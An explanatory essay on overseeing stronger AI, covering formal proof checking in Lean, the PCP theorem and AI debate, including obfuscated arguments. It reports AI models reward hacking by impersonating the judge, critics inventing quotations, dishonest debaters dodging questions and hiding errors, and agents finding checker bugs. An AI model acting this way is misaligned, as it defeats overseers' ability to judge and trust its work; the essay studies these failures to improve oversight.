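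Nobody could yet explain the whole proof in ordinary mathematical language. A guide that Rubinstein wrote with the help of several AI models had reached 265 pages by 22 November, and it still relied on thirteen hypotheses that it did not prove. People had excellent grounds for believing the theorem but had only begun to understand why it was true, so the proof did not meet the demanding aim for oversight described earlier, that a person should fully understand why an answer is correct.

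Alessandro Masullo's informal attempt, a 940-page draft proof of the hypothesis, appeared on the same day as Alpöge's. According to Torres, readers using AI models reported problems in it within hours. A mathematician still had to decide whether each problem was real and whether Masullo could repair it. A later section covers models trained specifically to grade informal proofs.

### What a person still has to check

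A computer can check that a proof proves a formal statement, but not that the statement means what its author intended. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, gives an example in *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on the blog Xena. Fermat's Last Theorem says that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is 3 or more. A natural way to write this in Lean uses its type for natural numbers, which includes zero. The resulting statement is false, because 0³ + 0³ = 0³.

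That mistake would do little harm, since nobody could prove the false statement. A statement that is true but weaker than the intended one is more dangerous, because the proof will pass. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, many of them with Lean code. Of the 290 results with code, Buzzard counted about 38 where the code did not state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to settle Lech's conjecture, a question in algebra open since 1960, but its main Lean theorem is only a corollary from the paper. OpenAI had never said that the code covered the main results, but a reader who saw a paper with working Lean code might easily assume so. Three of the papers without Lean code contained a sign error, and their authors later withdrew them.

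The Riemann hypothesis was a favourable case. Its formal statement takes one line and belongs to Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics, where experts had examined it. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) describes the statement more than a year before the proof existed, so nobody could have adjusted it to suit the proof. In words, the statement is that if the zeta function is zero at s, and s is neither 1 nor one of the trivial zeros −2, −4, −6 and so on, then the real part of s is ½. A mathematician can compare that with a textbook in a few minutes, although the comparison also relies on Mathlib's definition of the zeta function.

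Other statements take much longer to check. The company Axiom has formalised the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists the basic building blocks of finite symmetry. The formal statement relies on about 5,600 lines of definitions in a library written by AI, and Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked them carefully. So the amount of human work needed to judge a proof depends on the length of the statement and its definitions, and hardly at all on the length of the proof.

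The checking program may also contain mistakes. De Moura (2026) writes in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* that AI agents have become very effective at finding vulnerabilities in Lean's kernel. Someone could in principle use such a bug to make the kernel accept a false proof. Breitner (2026), in *Riemann con leche*, had not seen an AI agent try this unprompted, but he responded to the risk by building a new checker and proving that it never accepts a false theorem. Lean's users also run several independently written checkers on the same proof, because these are unlikely to share a bug. They ran both kinds of checker on the Riemann proof.

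### The PCP theorem

Lean checks every step of a proof. The PCP (probabilistically checkable proofs) theorem, from the early 1990s, shows that a judge can instead read only a few bits of a proof and be almost certain that it is correct. The claimant must first rewrite the proof in a special format, which a computer can do. In this format, any error affects so much of the text that reading a few random bits is very likely to reveal it.

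Arora's *How NP Got a New Definition* illustrates the PCP theorem with an imaginary proof of the Riemann hypothesis several thousand pages long. After the proof is rewritten, a judge can reach a verdict from as few as three bits, and reading 300 bits reduces the chance of accepting a wrong proof to about 1 in 2¹⁰⁰. A correct proof always passes. If the hypothesis is false, the judge will almost certainly reject any text the claimant submits. The number of bits the judge reads doesn't grow with the length of the proof, so padding the proof no longer helps the claimant.

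The rewriting uses error-correcting codes, which turn a small difference between two messages into a large difference between their encoded versions. Copying the faulty line many times would not work, because a dishonest claimant would leave the copies out.

A simplified example shows how one error can spread. Suppose each step in a 1,000-step proof gets a score of 0 if it is valid and some other number if it isn't. These scores become the coefficients of a polynomial, an expression such as 4 + 7x + 2x². If every step is valid, all the coefficients are 0 and the polynomial equals 0 for every x. If even one step is wrong, then by a basic theorem of algebra the polynomial equals 0 for at most 999 values of x. In a table of its values at 100,000 different points, at least 99 per cent of the entries would then differ from 0, so checking one entry at random would almost certainly expose the error.

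A dishonest claimant could fill the table with zeros. Preventing this is most of the difficulty in proving the PCP theorem. The claimant must also supply an encoded copy of the proof, and the judge tests at random whether its parts fit together. One test is for tables that should follow a simple additive rule. The judge picks two inputs at random and checks that the entry for their sum equals the sum of their entries. If the claimant would have to change a fifth of the table to make it follow such a rule, the table fails the test at least one time in ten, and the judge can repeat the test as often as necessary.

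The rewriting makes the proof longer. *Quasi-Linear Size PCPs with Small Soundness from HDX* (2024) describes a construction by Irit Dinur that turns a proof of length n into one of length n multiplied by a fixed power of log n. That power can be very large. For a related kind of proof that must also keep its contents secret, *Zero Knowledge for Free up to Linear Query Bounds* (2026) derives an upper bound on length with a power above 33. For a proof with a billion symbols, that bound would allow the rewritten version to be more than 10⁴⁰ times as long. The bound serves a theoretical purpose, and other constructions may do far better, but the possible increase in length explains why a mathematician with a Lean file would rather have a computer read the whole file.

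The theorem also applies only to claims stated in a formal system. The computer that rewrites the proof needs exact rules for which steps are allowed, and Arora warns that computers do not understand English. Language models can now translate English into Lean, but someone still has to check that they translated the claim correctly.

### Making the claimant do the work

With both Lean and the PCP theorem, refutation takes little work because the claimant has to put the argument in a checkable form. The same approach can work outside mathematics. Suppose the city refused to read the bus report until the consultancy had linked each statistic to the row and column of its source. The consultancy would have to do the 50 hours of tracing that it had left to its readers. A program could then compare all 300 figures with their sources in seconds and would find the figure of 40 that should have been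 4. If the consultancy added more true statistics, it would only have more links to supply.

The requirement can force honest claimants to do a great deal of extra work to establish something true. Hales was willing to organise 20 work-years of effort, but most authors would have given up. AI reduces this work where it can do the translation, as it did for Fermat's Last Theorem.

The links would not expose an accurate figure that misleads, as in the strike version of the example. Much of what an overseer has to judge is of this kind, including policy advice and research plans, and nobody knows how to write it in a form a kernel could check. The overseer then needs someone who can find the weak point and explain it to a judge.

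## Debate: one refuted point decides the outcome

In AI debate, a second model looks for the weak point and earns its reward by beating the model that made the claim. Irving and colleagues set out the simplest version in five steps:

1. Two models, which can be copies of each other, receive the same question.
2. Each model states an answer. They may give the same one.
3. They take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit.
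4. A judge reads the exchange and decides which model wins, for instance the one that "said the most useful true thing".
5. The reward is zero-sum, so whatever one model gains, the other loses.

Developers train the models by having them play this game many times. After training, users can take the models' answers without running debates, because the debates served only to reward honest answers.

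The 2018 paper illustrates the game with a question about where to go on holiday. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali. Alice replies that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob answers that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. A judge who heard only the two opening answers would have picked Bali because it sounds warmer, without thinking about passports. The exchange ends when one side has nothing left to say that would change the judge's mind.

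Neither debater mentions the average temperature in Alaska or the beaches. The full case for either destination is a tree with a branch for every point and every possible reply, far too large to show to a person. A debate follows one path through the tree. If both debaters are strong, each picks the reply that most damages the other's case, so the path runs through the points that matter. Irving and colleagues compare this to an amateur watching two professionals play one game of Go. The amateur can't evaluate the moves but can count the final score, and the winner is probably the better player.

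Allowing replies extends debate beyond the single short proofs of NP. Let the judge's verdict on question q be H(q, x, y), where x is Alice's statement and y is Bob's reply. Alice needs an x for which the verdict is "yes" whatever y Bob chooses. When the number of statements can grow as a fixed power of the size of the question, perfect play settles every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, even if it needs an enormous amount of time.

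### Why a flood of claims doesn't help

Competitive debaters lose credit for every argument they leave unanswered, but in AI debate, refuting one claim is enough to win. A Gish gallop then gives the opponent more chances to win, so a debater does best to make only claims the opponent cannot refute.

Debates can be short only because one refuted point decides the outcome. If a reply had to cover every point, the transcript would grow with the whole tree of arguments. Irving and colleagues expect some judges to find this rule unnatural. Suppose Alice shows that Bob's weaker point is misleading. The judge may still believe Bob because his other point is emotionally convincing, much as Scott's audiences wondered about the claims nobody had answered. Irving and colleagues propose explicitly instructing judges to follow the rule.

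The rules also keep a challenger from objecting to everything. In another example from the paper, Alice says that a proof thousands of pages long is wrong and that its first mistake is Lemma 23.8 on page 1729. If Bob defends the lemma successfully, she can't move on to a different page, because she has already said where the first mistake is. The judge therefore only has to follow the dispute about that lemma.

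Losing on a single point makes sense for an argument in which every step must hold, such as a proof, but less sense when several pieces of weak evidence add up to a strong case. For example, a consultancy might cite ticket sales, a passenger survey, drivers' reports and traffic counts to argue that a fare cut raised bus ridership. If the survey turns out to be poor, the conclusion becomes less certain but may well be true.

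Irving and colleagues suggest that debaters state their confidence in each point, so that an opponent can attack a weak point only if the debater who made it overstated it. Alternatively, one debater could summarise how the evidence adds up, and the other could challenge any part of the summary. This works perfectly when the pieces of evidence combine by a simple operation such as addition. They leave open whether it works in general, and warn that people often judge probabilistic arguments badly.

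Stated confidence also needs the right scoring. Barnes and Christiano, in *Debate update*, consider a claim with a 98 per cent chance of being true. The honest debater says 98 per cent and the dishonest one says 99.99. If the win goes to whoever gave the higher probability to what turns out to be the case, the exaggerator wins 98 times in 100. Their repair is to score each debater by the logarithm of the probability given to the actual outcome. The exaggerator then gains ln(0.9999/0.98), or about 0.02, when the claim is true and loses ln(0.02/0.0001), or about 5.3, when it is false. The average result is

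0.98 × 0.02 − 0.02 × 5.3 ≈ −0.09

so exaggeration loses on average, provided that the debaters maximise their expected score and not their number of wins.

### Counting primes by halves

Irving and colleagues use prime numbers to show how a judge can settle a dispute over a huge calculation by checking one small piece of it. In a small version of their example, Alice claims there are seven primes from 1 to 16, when there are six (2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13). She must say how many lie in each half of the range. Bob names a half where her count is wrong, she splits that half in the same way, and they continue until the judge has only a single number to check.

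| Range | Alice's count | Her counts for the two halves | Half that Bob disputes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–16 | 7 | 4 in 1–8, 3 in 9–16 | 9–16 |
| 9–16 | 3 | 1 in 9–12, 2 in 13–16 | 13–16 |
| 13–16 | 2 | 1 in 13–14, 1 in 15–16 | 15–16 |
| 15–16 | 1 | 1 for 15, 0 for 16 | 15 |

Alice ends up claiming that 15 is prime. The judge sees that 15 is 3 × 5 and gives Bob the win. Until then, the judge only had to check that each pair of counts Alice gave added up to the previous count. If a total is false and the two halves add up to it, at least one half must also be false, so splitting a false count always leaves Alice with another false count. If her original total had been right, she could have answered every challenge truthfully, and Bob could not have won.

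Each split halves the range, so a range of N numbers needs log₂ N splits. A range of 16 numbers needs 4 splits, and a range of about a million needs 20. Without the debate, a judge would have to test each of the million numbers.

Bob can name the false half only if he knows how many primes it really contains. For numbers of up to n binary digits, the best counting method known when the paper appeared took around 2^(n/2) steps. With 200 digits, that is about 10³⁰ steps, far beyond any computer. The judge would still see only 200 splits and one number to test, but no real debater could do the counting that Bob's role requires.

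### How little the judge has to read

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Debate is efficient with your time*, measure the judge's share of the work by debate query complexity, the smallest number of bits a judge must read, from the question and the transcript together, to be sure of deciding correctly. They treat a computation as a circuit of gates, each of which takes two bits and outputs one. For example, an AND gate outputs 1 only if both its inputs are 1.

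Alice writes down the output of every gate. Bob either accepts her work or gives the number of one gate whose output doesn't follow from its inputs. The judge reads that number, which takes log₂(size) bits for a circuit with "size" gates, then reads Alice's output for the gate and its two inputs. The total is at most

log₂(size) + 3

For a million gates, naming one takes 20 bits, so the judge reads 23. A billion gates would raise the total to only 33.

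If the answer depends on every one of n input bits, the judge in any debate must read at least about log₂ n bits. Brown-Cohen and colleagues also prove that a number of bits proportional to log n is enough for every problem that debate can settle efficiently, even if the original judge had to do a long calculation. In those cases, Alice carries out the judge's calculation and Bob looks for an error in it. A debate judge doesn't need the rewritten proof or random checks used in the PCP theorem, because an opponent points out where to look.

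These bounds cover only the judge's work. Brown-Cohen and colleagues assume that both debaters have unlimited computing power, so Bob can find a wrong gate without effort. In practice, Bob might have to recompute all million gates, which is as much work as Alice did, and Alice still has to write out a million bits. The number of bits is also a poor measure of human effort outside formal problems, because anyone can check an AND gate in seconds but might need an afternoon to check one step in an argument about transport policy.

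### People debating physics

OpenAI tested the game with people in the second half of 2019. *Writeup*, by Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, describes debates over questions from *Thinking Physics*, a book of short problems that confuse most people but need little mathematics. One is whether the water level rises, falls or stays the same when a floating ice cube containing a large air bubble melts. One debater honestly defended the right answer and the other defended a worse one, before a judge who knew less physics than either of them.

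The team wanted judges to pick the right answer more than 90 per cent of the time after at most ten minutes of reading. It set the target this high because a slight edge for honesty would not show that dishonest arguments were fundamentally weaker. Early debates in which people wrote freely did not work reliably, even when clever and motivated judges spent about an hour on them.

The dishonest debater ignored questions, pretended not to understand them or asked new ones, although in theory the honest debater should be able to go straight to the flaw and keep the discussion there. In one exchange about an iceberg of uneven density, the dishonest debater asked what "density varying" meant and then demanded an explanation of something else. Judges lost track of which objections the debaters had answered.

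The debater who set the terms of the discussion also had an advantage. A dishonest debater could break the problem down in a misleading way and then make only true statements within that framework. The honest debater did worse when it could only attack such a case than when it could build its own. Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher, worried more generally that attacking and defending might not be equally hard, a known problem in competitive policy debate. If attacking is easier, a dishonest challenger can make a true answer look bad. The team therefore had both debaters move simultaneously, each making a case and attacking the other's.

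### Repairs to the rules

Barnes and colleagues replaced free conversation with structured rounds. In each round, each debater has up to 250 characters to state a position and support it with two to four claims, then another 250 for objections. The opponent accepts or contests each objection. One contested objection becomes the whole subject of the next round, and the last round decides the debate. Debaters can no longer avoid an awkward question by changing the subject, and the judge has a narrow dispute to settle.

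The short limits that save the judge time also made ambiguity a worse problem, because few ideas in physics can be stated unambiguously in 250 characters. One dishonest argument claimed that when the air escapes from an iceberg, "the iceberg" sinks lower, its displacement increases and the water spills over. If "the iceberg" means only the ice, its displacement does increase, but the total displacement need not, so it doesn't follow that the water spills. If it includes the air, the argument fails earlier, because the air escapes and doesn't sink. The dishonest debater could use whichever meaning helped defend the part under attack.

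The team responded by adding cross-examination. A developer can save a copy of an AI debater when it makes a statement, and the opponent can later ask that copy what the statement meant. The copy has no information about later attacks on the argument, so it can't adjust its answer to them. If the copies answer consistently, the honest debater knows which part of the argument to attack, and if they contradict each other, it shows the judge the contradiction. The questioning happens outside the main debate, so it takes none of the judge's time until a debater quotes an answer.

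In another example, a dishonest debater claims there are five primes up to 10, when there are four. The debater counts three up to 5 and two "between 5 and 10". If "between" includes 5, the two primes are 5 and 7, but then the total counts 5 twice. If it excludes 5, 7 is the only one. A copy that has to choose a meaning exposes one error or the other.

Human debaters can't be copied, so the experiments with them approximated the rule. If an answer under cross-examination surprised the questioner, the players went back to the earlier round and replayed the debate with that answer fixed. Barnes told the podcaster Daniel Filan that questioning saved copies was one of the things that made their version of debate feel much more promising.

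An experiment in the 2018 paper also suggests that liars do worse when they must commit to a claim in advance. An image classifier acted as judge and saw only six pixels of a handwritten digit, which two programs took turns to reveal. One argued for the true digit and the other for a false one. The honest program won 88.9 per cent of the time when the liar had to name its false digit in advance, and 74.4 per cent when the liar could change its answer. With six random pixels and no debate, the judge was right 59.4 per cent of the time. Unlike statements in a debate, however, the pixels could not be false.

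By 2020 Barnes and Christiano had added two more repairs. One deals with arguments whose claims are all true but mislead when combined, like the bus report that left out the strike. It adds to each round the question of which answer is better given everything said so far, and the honest debater can choose to argue about that question.

The other rule requires a debater to give up a little of its score to choose where the debate goes next. If neither debater offers, the debate ends. If one offers, that debater chooses, and if both offer, chance decides between them. Without this rule, if chance decides who picks the next subject, a dishonest debater can return to the same question whenever its turn comes, and the debate never reaches anything the judge can settle. Under the rule, a debater loses points by stalling, while one who knows where the flaw is should recover the points by winning.

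Barnes and Christiano still found that a dishonest debater could often build a long argument whose error neither side could locate, and they had no way to fix this.

### What judges gain from debates between language models

Most experiments with language models compare debate with consultancy, in which one model argues for an assigned answer and nobody opposes it. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) summarises the early results, which depended on what the judge could see. In 2024 Akbir Khan and colleagues found that debates between stronger models helped weaker judges who could not see the story the questions were about. When Zachary Kenton and colleagues removed this difference in information the same year, debate did not consistently beat asking the judge directly.

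Part of debate's advantage in the first kind of experiment may come from quotation. Each debater can very easily show an error by quoting passages that the other would prefer to leave out. Consultancy was also a weak comparison in some tests. In the talk *Empirical Progress on Debate*, the speaker says one AI judge believed the consultant about 90 per cent of the time. Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024), in *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, repeated the comparison with a better-calibrated judge. That judge, which again could not see the story, still became more accurate as the debaters became more skilled.

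Human judges have done modestly better with debate than with consultancy. Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, asked people with mainstream or sceptical views of COVID-19 to judge factual claims about it. Both groups were more accurate with debate than with consultancy. The accuracy of people with mainstream views fell from 65.5 to 52.6 per cent when a consultant disagreed with them, because nobody was there to answer the consultant.

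Carro and colleagues had people judge statements about unfamiliar science and technology, such as mirror life (organisms built from mirror-image molecules). One copy of Claude Opus 4.5 argued for a true statement and another for a false one, so the judges' accuracy is also the honest side's win rate. Accuracy rose from 41.3 per cent before the debate to 57.6 per cent after it. With consultancy, it stayed roughly the same (51.3 per cent before and 48.8 after). Because the debate group started ten points lower, the nine-point gap between the final scores is a more cautious estimate of the benefit than the 16-point rise. With about 100 people in each condition, a gap of that size could be due to chance.

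Either way, the honest debater won far less often than OpenAI's target of 90 per cent. Combining several judges' verdicts, weighted by their confidence, raised accuracy from 45.8 to 65.3 per cent, but each debate then took several judges' time. Letting the judges discuss the debate brought no further improvement.

Style can also sway a judge. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) had 369 people judge AI debates about detective stories. They found that rhetoric designed to exploit common biases moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points towards whichever side used it. Judges identified the culprit 63 per cent of the time when the honest side spoke first, but only 41 per cent when it spoke second. Irving and colleagues had suggested holding each debate twice with the order reversed, which would deal with the order effect but double the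 judge's reading.

### When the judge is a model

Carro and colleagues found no consistent benefit from debate when weaker models judged. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9 to 90.4 per cent. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85.3 to 78.9 per cent, though this drop may have been due to chance, and that of the small model Gemma-3-4B fell from 72.3 to 47.5 per cent.

In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) offer an explanation for such mixed results. They tested debate on programming problems and visual logic puzzles, where the judge could see the whole problem and the proposed answer. One model proposed an answer, another agreed or disagreed with it, and a weaker model judged. Debate beat consultancy for three of five pairs of models, by 7 to 16 points on a measure that weights recognising correct and incorrect answers equally. The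 other two pairs showed no benefit.

In the three successful pairs, the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge checked what the critic said. In the other two, the critic and judge were about equally good, and the judge tended to report the criticism without testing it. Five pairs are too few to establish a rule, but the pattern fits the division of effort between them: a critic is useful if it finds errors the judge would miss and the judge then does some work to check them.

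Most of the gain came from judges accepting fewer wrong answers. That rate fell by 7 to 10 points, while they rejected right answers about as often as before. Further rounds of rebuttal made no measurable difference, so one criticism produced nearly all of the gain. However, the critic could agree with the answer, and both models could win, so the experiment tested the value of a second opinion more than the zero-sum game of 2018.

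Debate may also become inadequate for overseeing stronger models. Elasky and colleagues cite a comparison of four oversight games by Engels and colleagues (2025), in which debate succeeded most often for a given difference in strength between the overseer and the overseen model. Its success rate still fell as the overseen model grew stronger.

### Training models to win

In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) used debate to train a model at Google DeepMind on mathematics problems. One copy, the solver, wrote a solution, and another, the critic, argued that the solution was wrong. A weaker model voted eight times. If six of the votes went to the solver, the solver's reward was 0.75 and the critic's was 0.25. The researchers knew the correct answers but used them only to measure progress.

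Without a critic, the solver soon learned to exploit the judge. Its reward kept rising while its answers got worse. By the time training was 30 per cent complete, about 90 per cent of its solutions contained passages that impersonated the judge. The judge's written assessments shrank from 3,000 words to 500.

With a critic, the judge stayed reliable for much longer. The solver's accuracy peaked at 74.7 per cent, compared with 72.6 without the critic, and then held steady. A model trained directly on the correct answers reached 77.3. The stability matters more than the small gain in accuracy, because developers who lack the correct answers can't tell when to stop training.

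The critic also had to be restrained, because in early runs it won almost every debate by writing long criticisms, which the judge favoured. Limits of 50 to 150 words prevented this but left less room to explain a subtle error. When Kenton and colleagues weakened the judge, the critic invented quotations and the judge often believed them. Letting the solver reply offset much of the damage. Kenton and colleagues describe a similar experiment by Wells and colleagues (2026), in which the solver became more accurate but the critic learned to win with spurious objections.

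A zero-sum reward also discourages a critic from admitting that an answer is right. Kenton and colleagues instructed their critic to confirm correct solutions, and early in training it often did. By the end it rarely conceded, and it sometimes quibbled about the wording of the problem. Each such objection adds to the judge's work, even when the judge rejects it.

Kenton and colleagues also used the correct answers to train the critic in two other ways, and it learned to find errors more easily than to show them. The critic learned to say accurately whether a solution was right when it was rewarded for doing so. When it was rewarded for persuading the judge of the true verdict, it improved only slowly, perhaps because the judge was inconsistent or hard to persuade.

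## Obfuscated arguments: errors that neither debater can locate

Debate spares the judge a long search only if the challenger can name the faulty step. The challenger can't do this with the long arguments that Barnes and Christiano called obfuscated arguments, a problem they had no way to fix. Both debaters know that the conclusion is false, perhaps because they solved the problem another way. A few of the many steps are wrong, but neither debater can find them with a reasonable amount of work. Cross-examining a saved copy of the dishonest debater doesn't help, because the copy can't find them either.

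If one step in 1,000 is wrong, the honest debater can truthfully say only that each step has a 99.9 per cent chance of being right, while the dishonest debater says that every step is right. Whichever step the judge checks will almost certainly be correct, and the dishonest debater will have been more confident about it.

Irving and colleagues had already recognised that perfect play in a debate might take more computing power than any debater has. Barnes and Christiano added that people debating in ordinary language could often create this situation on purpose, in ways that were hard to distinguish from honest argument.

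### The RSA-2048 example

RSA-2048 is a 617-digit number, made by multiplying two large primes that its makers kept secret. Suppose two debaters disagree about whether it is prime. The honest debater runs a primality test, a fast calculation that can show a number isn't prime without finding its factors, and gives a proof that the test works. The dishonest debater says RSA-2048 is prime and supports this with two claims: it has no prime factor below some number X, and none above X except itself.

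For the example to work, both claims must cover only numbers up to the square root of RSA-2048. Ruling out prime factors in that range would be enough to show that RSA-2048 is prime, because any number that isn't prime has a prime factor no larger than its square root. Barnes and Christiano don't mention this limit, but without it the honest debater could always name a false claim. One of the secret primes is smaller than the square root and the other is larger, so the claim about numbers above X is false if X is below the square root, and the claim about numbers below X is false if X is above it.

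With the limit in place, exactly one claim is false, and a debater who could reliably identify it could factor the number. The debater would keep splitting the false half in two and identifying which new half was false, as Bob did with Alice's count of the primes up to 16. The range holds fewer than 2¹⁰²⁴ numbers, so at most 1,024 splits would leave only the prime factor. A debater who guessed at each of 1,024 splits would have one chance in 2¹⁰²⁴ of finding the factor. If any guess was wrong, the judge's one division would leave a remainder, showing that the dishonest debater's last claim was true.

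Nobody had publicly factored RSA-2048 by 1 December 2026, according to the monitoring site *Is RSA broken?* (2026). The public record was the 270-digit RSA-896, which Weis reports factoring with Claude in September (*RSA-896*, 2026). The site estimates that RSA-2048 would be about 35 billion times harder to factor than RSA-896 with the best standard method. On 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that their researchers had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. CyberScoop's *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat to the public’* (2026) reports that neither the companies nor the government had named the affected standards, so it is unclear whether the weaknesses concern factoring. If someone found a fast way to factor, this example would no longer work, but a dishonest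 debater could use any other search that is too hard for both sides.

### What the judge sees

The dishonest debater can make the same complaint about the honest side's proof, that it contains a mistake that is too hard to find. The judge then sees nearly the same thing whether or not the long argument is sound.

| | Sound argument for a true conclusion | Obfuscated argument for a false one |
|---|---|---|
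| Claimant's position | Every step is right | Every step is right |
| Challenger's position | Some step is wrong, but I can't find it | Some step is wrong, but I can't find it |
| Result when the judge checks a step | Always right | Almost always right |

A judge learns very little from checking a few steps at random. If the judge knows that a 1,000-step argument has either one error or none, and starts out undecided between the two, then finding 50 steps correct should raise the judge's confidence in the argument only from 50 to about 51 per cent, by the formula for a passed check.

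No simple rule for the verdict solves this. If the challenger loses whenever it can't locate an error, a dishonest claimant can win with an obfuscated argument, but if the claimant loses, a dishonest challenger can defeat any long, correct argument by alleging an error somewhere. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) describes obfuscated arguments as a way for a dishonest debater to force a draw. Barnes told Filan that draws worried her as much as dishonest wins, because a debate that always ends in a draw is useless for training.

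Barnes and Christiano don't think the RSA-2048 example would cause trouble in practice. The proof that the primality test works is fairly short, and finding a mistake in it should be much easier than factoring a 617-digit number. If the dishonest debater can't point to a mistake in the proof, there probably isn't one. The honest debater could explain this to the judge, and the rules could ban arguments that depend on a search everyone knows to be hard.

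The difficulty is greater when the judge doesn't know how hard an error would be to find. The honest debater may not know either, or may know only from long experience, which the judge lacks. Even experts can miss an error for years, as they did with Kempe's four-colour proof.

### Arguments about icebergs and trains

In the physics experiments, Barnes and Christiano could apparently construct obfuscated arguments for every question they were studying. They published three, about icebergs, a circular train track and a ball on a string. Each is a tree of questions in which the dishonest answers on one level are supposed to imply the dishonest answer to the question above them. A tree is flawed if this implication fails anywhere, or if one of the dishonest answers is plainly worse than the honest one. Near the top of the trees, Barnes and Christiano couldn't tell which half contained the flaw,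 and they saw no easy way to find it except by reading every question.

They also drew parts of two honest arguments for comparison, and these were long too. One had around 30 questions with less than half of the tree written out. The other, about icebergs, had more than 20, and only one of its branches had reached a question simple enough to judge. The honest side would probably have lost if the judge had ruled on one of its intermediate questions. It would have had to rebuild that part of the argument around all the forces on the iceberg, including the buoyancy of the air.

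The debaters hardly disagreed at the ends of the branches in the larger honest tree. At the widest gap, one debater gave a probability of about 100 per cent and the other gave 96 per cent. One would expect a gap of that size if a challenger alleged a single error that was equally likely to be in any of 25 places, since each place would have a 4 per cent chance of being wrong.

To side with the honest debater on such a question, the judge often had to be at least 99 per cent sure of the answer. The logarithmic scoring described earlier shows why. If the honest debater says 99.9 per cent and the dishonest one says 96, the honest debater gains ln(0.999/0.96), or about 0.04, when the claim is true and loses ln(0.04/0.001), or about 3.69, when it is false. A judge who puts the probability at p therefore expects the honest debater to come out ahead only if

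0.04p > 3.69(1 − p)

which requires p to be about 99 per cent or more. Barnes and Christiano thought this was probably too much to ask of a judge.

The experimental evidence is thin. Barnes told Filan in 2021 that the team had invented a number of obfuscated arguments and looked them over, but had not robustly shown by experiment that the strategy works. Nor had it systematically tested whether other experts could find the errors. People may also be worse than trained models at constructing such arguments. In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025) take the natural emergence of obfuscation in these experiments as a sign that models may drift towards it in some settings. The physics trees are good evidence that someone can build such an argument outside cryptography, but they don't show how often a model trained to win debates would do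 so.

### What a debater with limited computing can establish

The proof that debate can settle every problem in PSPACE assumes that the debaters have unlimited computing power. Cross-examination had extended the result, on the same assumption, to NEXP, a class that includes problems whose proofs are far too long to write out. Barnes and Christiano never expected real models to have unlimited power, but they hoped that models would learn shortcuts good enough to pick the right path through an enormous argument. They later decided that this was too optimistic. They concluded that if the honest debater's computing is limited, the judge can essentially trust only conclusions that the debater could verify within that limit.

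Debate with such debaters can only solve problems in the complexity class MA, named after Merlin and Arthur. Merlin writes down a complete proof of manageable length. Arthur must check it in a reasonable time, but may use random numbers and accept a small chance of error. MA is roughly NP with this randomness added. It doesn't cover arguments too large for anyone to write out, which are the ones that made debate attractive.

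*Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*, posted in 2024, describes how debate can stop saving work when neither debater can locate an error. Suppose a model solves a problem in 1,000 steps that only it can follow, and each of them expands into 1,000 steps that a person could check. Writing everything out for a person takes a million steps. In a debate, the claimant lists its own 1,000 steps, the challenger picks a wrong one, and the claimant expands only that, for a total of 2,000. But if neither debater can tell which of the 1,000 is wrong, the challenger has to check the expansion of every step, and the total goes back to about a million, even though the judge still reads just one step.

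Barnes and Christiano point out that debaters with that much computing power don't need a complicated debate. Each can write out its whole argument, and a model trained to imitate a human checker can read every line. A reader of their post suggested a similar scheme, in which each debater writes a full case at the start and the opponent quotes the weak passages. The reply was that debate would probably run much like this in practice, but that the scheme works only for arguments short enough to write down.

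An argument can cause this problem without failing at a single wrong step. Li, Xun and colleagues (2026), in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, imagine a model that bases a claim on a majority of the published research, with 50 of 99 papers said to support it. If one of the 50 is unsound, there is no majority, so a challenger has to check all 50. If the model has to defend each paper with another majority just as narrow, and this continues for three levels, there are 50³, or 125,000, places to check.

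Li and colleagues prove that no debate protocol can avoid a search of roughly this size if the best available way to divide the claim is that fragile at every level. Their proof treats human judgment as a black box, so the debaters and the judge can ask what a person would say about each question but can't use any pattern in the answers. A debate could do better only where human judgments have structure it can exploit.

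Two kinds of argument remain safe to rely on. The first kind is small enough for a random search to find a single error. The second kind is robust, meaning that the conclusion holds unless many steps are wrong. The protocols in the next section are designed to favour robust arguments. Barnes and Christiano believe that many important decisions can't be justified by either kind.

### Recognising an obfuscated argument

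Barnes and Christiano considered two signs that might help judges learn to reject obfuscated arguments, but honest arguments can show both. The first is that the argument doesn't follow the reasoning that led the debater to its answer. An honest debater who reached an answer by intuition also has to construct a different argument, because the judge doesn't share the intuition. The second is that the argument is long and depends on every step, which was also true of the honest physics trees.

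An expert may notice something odd about an argument that the judge can't see. Barnes told Filan that a long mechanical argument might look suspicious to her, because arguments from the conservation of energy are usually simpler, but that in quantum physics she would have no idea which kinds of argument were reasonable. One reader proposed that the honest debater start a separate debate about whether the argument was obfuscated. The reply was that the expert's reasons may come from having solved many physics problems, and such reasons are hard to defend step by step.

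Obfuscation may also be harder than the factoring example suggests. The dishonest debater has to spread the possible error thinly over many steps. A commenter on the 2024 post suggested that this might be difficult on many subjects, and known to be difficult. Rohin Shah, summarising Barnes and Christiano's post for the Alignment Newsletter, was unsure whether the problem would matter in practice and thought general methods for making models robust might deal with it. Nobody in these discussions identified a sign that a judge could use to detect obfuscation.

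### Testing whether anyone would have found the error

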